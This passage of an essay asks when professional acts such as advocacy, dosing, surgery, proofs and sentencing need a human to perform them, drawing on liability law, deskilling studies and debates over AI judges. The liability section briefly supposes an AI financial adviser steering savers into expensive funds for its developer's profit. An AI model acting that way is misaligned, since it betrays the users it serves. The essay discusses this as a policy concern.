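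Checking also becomes harder to justify as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with AI reviewers in which the time to check a whole draft was set at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. With those figures, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If the drafting system improved until only 1% did, each full check would take 27 minutes and save an average of six. A sensible firm would then check only a sample, and a reviewer whose name stayed on every draft would mostly be there to take the blame.

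### Explaining work that somebody else did

The need for someone who can explain an act is a better reason to require personal performance than the need for someone to punish. An engineer who only approved a finished design may be unable to justify it except by saying that it looked right. Matthias describes a responsible person partly as someone who can explain "her intentions and beliefs" when asked, and a supervisor has no intentions about a choice she didn't make.

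Suppose a hospital's AI system sets a patient's dose of blood thinner too high, and the patient bleeds. The pharmacist who oversees the system was at home at the time, but the next morning she finds in the log that it read the patient's weight in pounds as kilograms. She can recalculate the dose with the right weight and search for other patients with the same error. A doctor who had set the dose himself might not remember it a month later, and he might be wrong about his reasons, as the judges in the war crimes experiment may have been.

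The pharmacist's case was easy because the mistake could be found. When a system's output depends on dozens of facts, its explanation may sound plausible without reflecting how it reached that output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations don't consistently stop people from following bad AI advice and sometimes increase their trust in it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that less experienced doctors benefited from a model's suggestions, but much less when the suggestions were biased. Showing the doctors more of the model's reasoning didn't restore the benefit.

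So a supervisor who only asks the system why it acted may learn very little. She also needs to vary the inputs and compare systems, as a lawyer would with machine evidence, and check the patient's records. That takes access, time and training. A medical licence doesn't prove that a doctor is qualified to supervise an AI system. Haupt, in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), imagines a licensed doctor who knows nothing about technology supervising one, and observes that supervision is useful only if the supervisor is qualified for it.

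With those means, the pharmacist can explain why the dose was too high, but she can't give her reasons for choosing it because the system chose it. The patient's family can still ask about her own decisions, such as why she let the system set doses overnight without a second check. Those questions may be more useful, since the answers affect whether another overdose will happen.

The pharmacist can't wait until afterwards to give an answer that somebody needed at the time, such as whether Huffman would drop a claim. Nor can she defend a choice about values that she didn't know the system was making. A larger dose of blood thinner makes a stroke less likely and bleeding more likely, so any system that sets doses has to trade one risk against the other. Citing the model's output doesn't justify that trade-off to a patient who would have chosen differently. To justify it, the pharmacist or the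 doctors she works with must have settled it before the system treated anyone, and have told patients about it, but they don't have to set each dose themselves.

### Professional, employer or developer?

Under current American law, an injured client can often sue several parties. According to ZwillGen, the professional is liable for malpractice, the firm for poor supervision, and the toolmaker for a defective product, while a regulator can take away the professional's licence. ZwillGen's article suggests that each party's liability should depend on how much control it has. Developers determine a system's basic behaviour, and the firms that use it decide what it may do and how closely to monitor it. On that principle, a professional who sees only the finished output would carry a small share of the liability.

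Two American bills introduced in 2025 would assign liability for AI errors differently. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers who publish certain information about their AI model from many lawsuits over errors it makes when a professional uses it for a client. The professional would remain liable. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let people sue the developer of a defective AI system much as they can sue the maker of a defective car. The EU has already taken that approach in a 2024 directive, which treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also makes the company responsible.

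Lummis's approach is reasonable for a doctor who ignores a clear warning that a model is unreliable for children. But it would also give developers a reason to keep a doctor involved whether or not she improves the result, because her involvement protects them. She can learn from published information that a model is wrong 2% of the time, but not which of today's answers are wrong, and the experiments suggest that she would miss many of the errors.

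ZwillGen also raises a problem that product liability doesn't solve. A professional owes clients loyalty as well as care, and a system can be safe, accurate and work as intended while favouring whatever earns its developer the most money. The article proposes placing a duty of loyalty on developers who sell AI as a substitute for a professional. It cites American pension law as a precedent, because that law imposes such a duty on anyone with discretionary control over a pension plan's money, even if they never deal with the plan's members. Under a similar rule, a saver whose AI adviser steered her into expensive funds could sue the company that built in the preference, whether or not a human adviser had approved the purchase.

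## Does doing the act prove that the person understands it?

Lawsuits come after the harm, but courts and universities often want to know beforehand whether someone understands the work they are presenting. They have long tested this by having the person present it to somebody who asks questions. If this works, it is a reason, unrelated to blame, to require people to perform the act in person.

### Questions that are hard to prepare for

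In Britain, a doctoral candidate usually has to defend her thesis in an oral examination, or viva, before at least two examiners. They have already read the thesis and want to know whether she did the work and understands it. Suppose she reports that a drug helped most of her 200 patients. An examiner may ask why she left out the 30 who stopped taking it, and then what would happen to her result if all 30 had got worse. She probably thought about this problem months ago if she did the analysis herself, but she has to work it out on the spot if a friend did it for her.

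Until recently, the easiest way for a candidate to look as if she understood her thesis under questioning was to understand it. She could memorise answers to the likely questions, but each new question depends on her last answer, so she would need to memorise so many that she would have learned the subject by the time she could handle every question.

A judge who questions an advocate also learns something about how well the advocate knows the case, though mostly as a by-product of the questioning. This is useful because the judge can't check every statement in the briefs, and an advocate who plainly knows the case is more likely to have described the record accurately.

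In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) observes that an essay used to be evidence of understanding and a case note evidence of professional judgment, but neither is reliable evidence now that AI can write both. Yao wants schools to assess both the work students do with AI and how well they can account for it. That makes live questioning more important, but students and lawyers can now get help answering live questions too.

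### What a fluent answer is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the advocates who appear before a judge have prepared properly. Prepared advocates answer a hard question fluently 90% of the time, and unprepared ones 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 advocates, 630 prepared and 60 unprepared ones will answer fluently. A fluent answer therefore raises the chance that the advocate has prepared from 70% to about 91% (630 out of 690).

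Now suppose every advocate has live help from AI. Prepared advocates answer fluently 95% of the time and unprepared ones 90% of the time. The judge hears 665 fluent answers from prepared advocates and 270 from unprepared ones, so a fluent answer raises the chance of preparation to only about 71%. A halting answer is also less informative. It lowers the chance to about 54%, compared with about 23% without AI.

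Asking more questions doesn't rescue the judge. If each answer were independent of the others, three fluent answers in a row would raise the chance of preparation above 99% without AI, but only to about 73% with it. (Real answers aren't independent, since an advocate may know one issue well and nothing else.)

With the AI, the judge hears 935 fluent answers instead of 690, so she should welcome it if she only wants good answers. But she needs to hear the advocate without it to know whether he understands the case.

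This argument therefore supports requiring people to perform the act unaided, and requiring only that a human perform it isn't enough. Huffman's lawyer was human and in the room, but his answers were still poor evidence of what he knew. The argument also gets stronger as AI improves, because better systems make unprepared advocates sound more like prepared ones. But it supports unaided performance only during the questioning. An advocate could spend a week learning the case from an AI tutor, and a judge could still find out how much she had learned by questioning her without it.

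### Why care, if the machine is right?

If the machine's answers are as good as a competent lawyer's, the judge might wonder why the advocate's understanding matters at all.

The usual reason for requiring a person who understands the work is that somebody has to catch the machine's mistakes. Even a system that performs as well as a competent professional will make some. But qualified doctors and teachers missed many of the errors that experimenters planted in AI's work, so understanding a subject does not ensure that a person will catch them. A second AI system might catch more, especially if a different company built it.

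Surprises are a better reason to require a human to perform the act. A system can match professionals on average and still do badly on a case unlike any it has seen. Better systems would reduce that problem, but some surprises have nothing to do with accuracy. If a hospital's AI crashes halfway through an examination, the doctor must be skilled enough to finish it well without the AI.

Clients also want advice. Suppose a lawyer tells a client to refuse a $40,000 settlement, and he replies that his wife has just lost her job. If the lawyer understands her advice, she can tell him whether the job loss changes it, but if she only passed on a chatbot's recommendation, she has to go back and ask the chatbot. The client could ask it himself, though, so this may be a better argument for doing without the lawyer than for requiring her to do the work.

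The strongest reason to require a human to perform the act concerns the profession as a whole. Somebody has to establish that a machine performs as well as people do, and test it again when the developer changes it. Sometimes measuring results is enough, as when a hospital counts how many patients survive. But judging which of two legal arguments is better takes people who know the law, and if no lawyer learns to argue without AI, there will eventually be nobody qualified to judge. No single lawyer causes this by relying on a chatbot, and no single client has much reason to object, so the profession can't leave it to individual choice. However, only enough lawyers to do the checking need to keep the skill.

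Yao reaches a similar conclusion about an imagined AI system that carries out any task flawlessly once people have set its goals. People would still need to choose those goals, justify relying on the system's results, challenge those results, refuse or redesign the system, and take part in the activities that teach them such judgment. Yao calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution" and thinks it is easy to miss because essays and reports keep getting better while fewer people can explain them.

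Yao assumes that the machine has no authority over goals, so, unsurprisingly, people still have to set them. But this assumption fairly describes a lawyer's chatbot, and Yao doesn't conclude that people must do everything themselves. A doctor doesn't need to calculate every risk score by hand, but should know enough to notice when a number makes no clinical sense.

### Testing people separately

A profession can test whether its members understand their work without making them do all of it. Airline pilots use the autopilot for most of a long flight, but airlines regularly test them in a simulator, where an instructor can make an engine fail on take-off. Pilots who can't cope don't fly until they can. This tests emergency skills better than years of uneventful flights do, and it endangers no passengers.

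American lawyers typically pass a bar examination at the start of their careers and never take another. If the profession were worried about AI, it could retest them every few years with no AI allowed. But such an examination can't show whether a lawyer has read the file for an upcoming hearing. Similarly, an engineer may know a great deal about bridges and still be unable to explain the choices in a design that was supposed to be in her responsible charge.

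Spot checks can help show whether a professional who uses AI understands the work. Suppose a court let lawyers use AI at hearings, but banned it in one hearing out of ten, chosen at random on the day. A lawyer with 20 hearings a year would have about an 88% chance of facing at least one without AI, which is a strong incentive to prepare for them all. A gentler version would ban AI for only ten minutes of every hearing. Either rule would give the judge better evidence of the lawyer's understanding than a rule that requires a human but allows AI help, and would cost clients less than a complete ban.

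An examination can measure a skill but doesn't maintain it. If doctors and lawyers get worse at a task when they stop doing it unaided, their professions need to give them practice as well as tests.

### Do people lose skills they hand over?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

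A fall of six percentage points is large for doctors with so much experience, and missed adenomas can kill. But nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, so the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could also be small.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across, which is easier to record than how often a doctor found an adenoma because it doesn't need a laboratory.

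| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate fell somewhat afterwards and, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Individually, six of the 13 did worse after using AI than before, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

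The trial had its own weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary practice over many months could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Even for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial is weak evidence against a moderate loss but fairly good evidence against a dramatic one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, but they warn that the doctors may have improved with time anyway.

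Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured how well they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, doctors would soon recover after a hospital withdrew the software, but they would be least prepared to work without it just after a sudden crash.

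### Learning a skill for the first time

The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned to examine a bowel without AI. A beginner who uses AI from the first day may never learn to do so. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who were new to the Python library Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

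The programmers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some in the group spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

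How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Programmers who handed the whole job to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who let it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. But the programmers chose these approaches themselves, so perhaps the keenest learners asked the most questions and would have done well anyway. The AI group also had only about 26 people, split among six patterns of use.

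Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, the difference between the two main groups is good evidence that AI caused the lower scores. The Polish study is weaker evidence of cause, but it measured something that matters to patients. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after a short task, so it doesn't show what a programmer would know after a year on the job. Their assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and The Decoder points out that newer coding agents need even less from the user, which could make the effect worse.

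*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly shown that AI can improve people's work while leaving their later unaided ability the same or lower. The effect depends a good deal on how they use it. The paper adds that nobody can yet tell how common this is outside experiments, because companies collect data on how people use AI at work but not on what they learn.

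On this evidence, the case for unaided work is strongest for beginners. A law firm could have new associates argue small motions without AI for two years, or a hospital could reserve some of each trainee's cases for unaided practice under supervision. Experienced people may need only an occasional refresher. These measures do not require every practitioner to do every act personally for an entire career.

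### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about what is left for them to do when a machine's work is correct. The program Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why.

Terence Tao and other Fields medallists, 25 in all, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, which is understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. Supervisors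 often choose a student's problem for the skills it will teach. The medallists fear that if companies mass-produce solutions, people will stop passing on the ideas behind them.

Mathematicians now face the same problem as the judge. A proof used to be good evidence of insight because it was so hard to produce without any, but AI now lets people submit proofs they don't understand. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for a better proxy, "motivated explanations". These introduce an idea only after the reader can see what problem it solves, and may start with a wrong attempt and repair it. He concedes that no program will ever check them as Lean checks proofs. A harder problem is that AI may learn to write them too. A machine-written explanation could still help its readers, but submitting one would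 show no more understanding than submitting a machine-written proof. Colleagues would have to question the person at a blackboard to find out what they knew.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, argues that mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems in order to understand, but others, including him, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell this second group that their temperament was wrong. But he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to another cube. He listed the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the last set rose by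 six each time. He made no progress on the theorem, but when a teacher later covered such sequences, he understood them much better for having found them himself. This is one very gifted child's experience, remembered half a century later, but it fits the programming experiment. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Two other critics replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, called understanding partly a luxury and noted that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results, but observed that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published. András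 Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but would not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

The medallists think other professions face the same problem, but the comparison with mathematics is limited. If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, a proof that nobody understands partly fails. Perna went to hospital to have his kidney stones removed, and a surgeon's deep understanding of kidneys mattered to him only because it made the operation more likely to go well. The medallists' argument applies to his case indirectly, because surgeons will have to be trained for later patients.

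### Whose name goes on the paper?

Authorship used to settle who deserved credit for a proof, who was responsible for its mistakes, and whom to ask about it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans and holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish, whatever tools they used. It also warns against announcing results in press releases or blog posts without a research paper, because other mathematicians then can't evaluate them properly.

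In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI systems shouldn't be authors because they can't be morally responsible for what they contribute, and that scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose what the AI did, and answer questions about it. This is a sound reason to keep a human name on a paper, but it is hard to reconcile with giving that person the credit. If an AI system found the proof, a list of human authors will mislead readers about who found it unless the paper also explains what the system did.

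In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators ignore any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and reward what remains, such as choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation, or taking responsibility for the result. That may be a fair way to value a contribution to mathematics, but it would be a bad way to assess a student, because a proof she worked out by herself is evidence of what she can do even if a machine could have produced it.

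Taking responsibility for correctness may also require less understanding than it used to. Once Lean has checked a proof, people mainly need to verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For a well-known conjecture, someone could do that and honestly vouch for the theorem without following the argument. If that person gave a seminar on the proof, the audience would probably discover the lack of understanding within a few questions, as long as the speaker had to answer without the AI.

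## Does it matter in itself that a human is there?

A seminar audience questions a mathematician to find out what she knows, so a good enough written test would make the questions unnecessary. Some arguments for involving a human, however, don't depend on any result. If they are right, a defendant or a grieving family loses something when a machine takes over, even if the machine does everything a person would have done.

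### Understanding and track records

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists, even if they became able to. He thought that these roles require one person to understand another, and that people can do this because they have lived human lives.

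The philosopher James Moor argued in 1979 that a computer's competence is an empirical question, which people can test by comparing its decisions with those of human experts. In his view, if the computer does better, refusing to use it means accepting avoidable harm. His one exception was that people should not let computers choose people's basic goals and values.

Moor's reply is convincing where understanding is a means to a good decision. Researchers have tested whether a program that never had a childhood can apply a precedent or relieve depression. The reply is less convincing where being understood is what the person wants. A widow who tells her sister about her husband's last week wants her sister to know what it was like. Telling a chatbot instead wouldn't achieve that, even if its answer were kinder and more perceptive.

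Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, defend a view close to Weizenbaum's. They criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines will be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. If those considerations should change the outcome, the objection to a machine that misses them is that it is less competent than a good judge. But many people also think that a judge who sends a mother to prison ought to find it hard, even if that makes no difference to the sentence. However, the mother can't tell whether the judge finds it hard, and someone who sentences forty people a week probably finds it easier every year.

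### Judged by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for an argument for human judgment that would hold even if machines outperformed people. They start from the idea that citizens of a democracy govern themselves as equals, so those who decide cases should be open to having similar decisions made about them. They call this role-reversibility. Jurors meet this condition because they could one day be defendants, which a machine never will be. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

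The argument explains the common intuition that if aristocrats could try peasants but never stand trial themselves, the peasants would have a complaint even if every verdict was correct.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. A machine has no land or privileges to protect, as an aristocratic judge would. The people who write its instructions do have interests, so it would be sensible to insist that it can try them too. That keeps much of the appeal of role-reversibility without requiring a human judge.

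Existing courts also meet only loosely the ideal that a judge could change places with the person in front of her. An American immigration judge is a US citizen, so she will never face deportation, and no adult in a juvenile court will be tried as a child. If those hearings are legitimate, a judge doesn't literally have to be able to change places. The argument fits juries best and hardly applies to medicine, since patients don't mind if a surgeon has never had the condition she treats.

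A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. If a court instructed a model to go easier on remorseful defendants, leniency would become a sentencing rule, and a defendant who met its conditions could demand it, whereas people usually think of mercy as something nobody is owed.

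In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, the defendant's remorse swayed the human judges but not GPT-4o. The judges may have been showing mercy or favouritism, which are hard for an observer to tell apart. Green's evidence on overridden risk scores suggests that a judge's leniency can depend on race. A legal system could instead leave mercy to a governor with the power to pardon, who acts openly and can be voted out. It would then need a human for the pardon but not necessarily for the trial.

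### Acting in the public's name

Dorfman and Harel first made their argument about private prisons and mercenaries, in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). They think punishment both confines a criminal and expresses the community's condemnation of the crime, and that only someone acting for the community can express that condemnation. A man who locks his burglar in a cellar for two years hasn't carried out a two-year sentence, even if he treats the burglar well. Similarly, they argue that the acts of a private prison company's guards remain the company's, even if the guards follow the state's orders exactly.

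On this view, an official acts for the state only if he puts the public's judgment before his own. That requires a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires and who stay open to direction from politicians. In their chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that a decision made in the public's name must be transparent, and that the public must be able to take part in it and challenge it. They think AI systems often fall short for structural reasons that better technology won't remove.

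Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, doubts in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) that even human officials can act in everyone's name. (He is not the Volokh who proposed judging AI by its opinions.) If a friend buys a present for him, he hasn't chosen it himself, however hard the friend tried to pick something he would like. A government acts for millions of people who disagree with each other, so it is even less plausible that they make its decisions themselves.

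He also observes that many respectable institutions, such as juries and independent agencies, aren't open to political direction. Judges fit the theory poorly, because a court that took directions from politicians would be a worse court. The theory therefore gives more support to human clerks in a ministry than to human judges, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect.

Volokh advises critics of privatisation to imagine a clever opponent who rewrites the contract to fix each problem they raise. The same advice is useful for critics of AI decisions. A government could publish its instructions to an AI system, invite citizens to debate them, and let anyone appeal against a decision. Those instructions might be easier to challenge than the habits of ten thousand clerks. A rewritten contract still can't supply condemnation, if Dorfman and Harel are right that it must come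 from someone. People who think punishment exists to deter crime have no reason to accept that premise, but many others believe that a court should tell a murderer that what he did was wrong.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

European data protection law comes closest to granting a general right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four kinds of reason for such a right and found that none justified it in general.

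Accuracy doesn't justify requiring a human, because machines often make fewer mistakes on tasks that both can do. The wish to take part in one's own case is a more promising reason, since people may want a say even if it changes nothing. But Huq points out that most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, so the law mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. The wish to speak also doesn't explain why the listener has to be human, unless people specifically want to be heard by a person.

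Huq also considers the complaint that machines judge people by statistics about others. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour. Huq allows that courts may need evidence like the friend's when they blame someone for a past act. But a machine can have that kind of evidence too, and a human judge may have only statistics.

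His remaining reasons concern wider effects. For example, human decisions are slow and expensive, which may restrain a government that would otherwise use its powers too freely. That reason depends on the results of having humans decide, and he thinks other safeguards could often achieve the same results more directly.

Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 defendants given a 20% risk go on to reoffend. Such a right would help someone who was refused bail because of a badly designed system, whereas a right to a human decision might just give him a less accurate judge. Adam-Prassl (2026) takes a similar view of the European right in *The Right to a Human Decision*, arguing that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to protecting dignity, and that the law needs other ways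 to support human agency.

Both are probably right to reject a general right, but Huq's argument covers less than his title suggests. He wrote about high-volume predictions, such as who will miss a court date. He doubted that machines could make moral decisions in the foreseeable future, so he never had to defend letting a machine find someone guilty. A reader could accept everything he says about bail scores and still want a person to pronounce the verdict.

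It is hard to say why a human's presence matters in itself. Defenders of this view often appeal to dignity, but Huq cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices used the word in five different senses. A better approach is to look at acts that clearly depend on who performs them and ask what the person contributes.

### Apologies, promises and bad news

A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient has to apologise herself, even if a machine drafts the apology. But another surgeon can't apologise on her behalf either, so this is a reason to require a particular person rather than just any human.

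A promise is similar because it binds whoever makes it. If Toms had promised Shinal when he would stop operating, that promise would have bound Toms. Apologies and promises therefore only weakly support a rule that a human, no matter which one, must perform an act.

When an American soldier dies on duty, the military sends uniformed representatives to tell the family in person. The family would have reason to mind getting an email instead, even though it would be quicker and the officer who visits may never have met the soldier. The visit shows that the death matters to the military, because someone had to put on the uniform, drive to the house and stay while the family cried. A message from a machine would show very little, because the machine could deliver a thousand of them in a second. If this explanation is right, an officer who read from a card and hurried off would also fail the family,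 even though a human had come in person.

Pastoral care has some of the same value. A volunteer who sits with a dying man gives him one of her limited afternoons. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot gives up nothing by keeping him company all night, so he hasn't received the same thing even if its conversation is better. This is the best reason to think that a machine's attention might be worth less to a therapy client too. But it only gives the client a reason to want a human, and many clients may care more about feeling better.

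Religions can also have their own rules about who must perform an act. A Catholic who wants absolution needs a priest, however good chatbots become, unless the Church changes its rules. Weddings are more flexible. Colorado lets couples marry without an officiant because the couple makes the vows.

Most acts that professions reserve for their members aren't much like the officer's visit. A clinician who approves a repeat prescription in ten seconds for a patient she has never met isn't giving him her attention. Checking a citation or milling a thigh bone doesn't express anything to anyone. When a profession defends its monopoly on such work by talking about the human touch, it is appealing to the value of other acts, which its members perform much less often.

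But professionals do perform those acts sometimes. A surgeon tells a family that the patient has died, and a judge tells a man that he will spend ten years in prison for what he did. The surgeon can break the news well even if a robot performed the operation, because she is only telling the family what happened. But the judge is blaming the man, which she can't do sincerely unless she has thought about what he did and concluded that he deserves it. If she only reads out a machine's sentence, the condemnation is as empty as an apology from an offender who hasn't read it. So if condemnation has to come from a person, that person has to consider the case and be free to disagree with the machine.

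### In the room or on a screen

In March 2019, a doctor told Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old patient at a hospital in Fremont, California, that he would soon die. The doctor spoke from a video screen on a wheeled robot, and Quintana's family was appalled. The doctor was human, so the family's complaint was that the doctor was not in the room. Part of that complaint was practical, since Quintana was hard of hearing and his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him.

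Another part was that the doctor hadn't come to the bedside. A video call from elsewhere in the building suggests that someone didn't think the visit worth making. A call from a son stuck on a ship in the Pacific suggests nothing of the kind, and his father may value it more than a visit from any doctor. So physical co-presence often matters as a sign of how much trouble someone took, and its meaning depends on how easily they could have come. (It also lets people hold hands, which no video link has managed.)

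The right to confront a witness raises the same question. Justice Scalia defended face-to-face confrontation in *Maryland v. Craig*, and one reason for it might be that anyone who helps to put a neighbour in prison should be willing to accuse her to her face. That is a fair demand to make of an adult, but much less fair to make of a six-year-old, who didn't decide to bring the case. A video link on which the accuser and the defendant could see each other would meet most of this demand, so the reason supports requiring a human witness more than it supports requiring the two to be in the same room. It doesn't apply to a security camera, which records a theft without accusing anyone.

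### Do people find machines less fair and less caring?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments that asked ordinary people how fair they found legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI judge. Participants rated the AI's proceedings as less fair. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some circumstances participants found the AI's proceedings no less fair than a human judge's.

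People's reasons for preferring the human judge had more to do with accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the litigant could speak or the judge understood the litigant's perspective. Most of the preference therefore seems instrumental, and it should weaken if AI judges prove accurate and people come to believe it.

The follow-up is more troubling. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some decisions came from a human, some from an algorithm, and some from a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The review eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. (The effect was complete among White and conservative participants and only partial among some others.)

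A court could apparently satisfy most people by hiring someone to glance at the machine's decisions and approve them. That person would give the defendant little attention and hardly any protection from mistakes. Even Engin and colleagues, who want a human to stay answerable for a core of state decisions, dispute that a human's formal presence is enough for accountability. Perceived fairness has some value, because people are more willing to obey procedures they think are fair. But it is an unreliable reason to require a human, because a token reviewer can make a procedure seem fair.

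Other experiments come closer to isolating a preference for humans as such. In studies published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies to accounts of their own emotional experiences, labelling some replies as human and others as AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, especially replies that expressed shared feeling or care. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that the human had used AI.

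AI had written all the replies, so the quality of the writing can't explain that difference. The participants seem to have valued the thought that somebody cared, but those who felt comforted by a "human" reply wrongly believed that a person had written it. This is a good reason to forbid companies to pass off a chatbot as a person, much as the law forbids a surgeon to send an unannounced substitute, but not a reason to forbid the chatbot itself.

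### What would people keep for themselves?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of an everyday task they would hand to an AI agent that could do all of it. Each person answered for one task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average | Would hand over none | Would hand over everything |
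| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 2.37 | – | 25.3% |
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | – | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People were most reluctant to involve AI in mental health, but even there about two-thirds of the answers allowed it some part. When asked how they would want AI to help with emotional distress, most described working alongside it, and one wanted "a sounding board". Across all areas, people trusted a human worker and a human working with AI about equally, and an AI agent alone somewhat less.

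The sample is probably biased towards AI, because everyone had used AI and 62% had a positive view of it. Many of the tasks were also things people do for themselves, such as booking a flight, so the answers are only rough evidence of what people want from a doctor or a judge.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by about 0.16 points on the scale after adjusting for other differences. Using AI may have made them more willing, or they may have tried it because they were already willing. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review piece about Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for AI ones. If so, a law based only on today's preferences should include a review date.

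### Whose preference counts?

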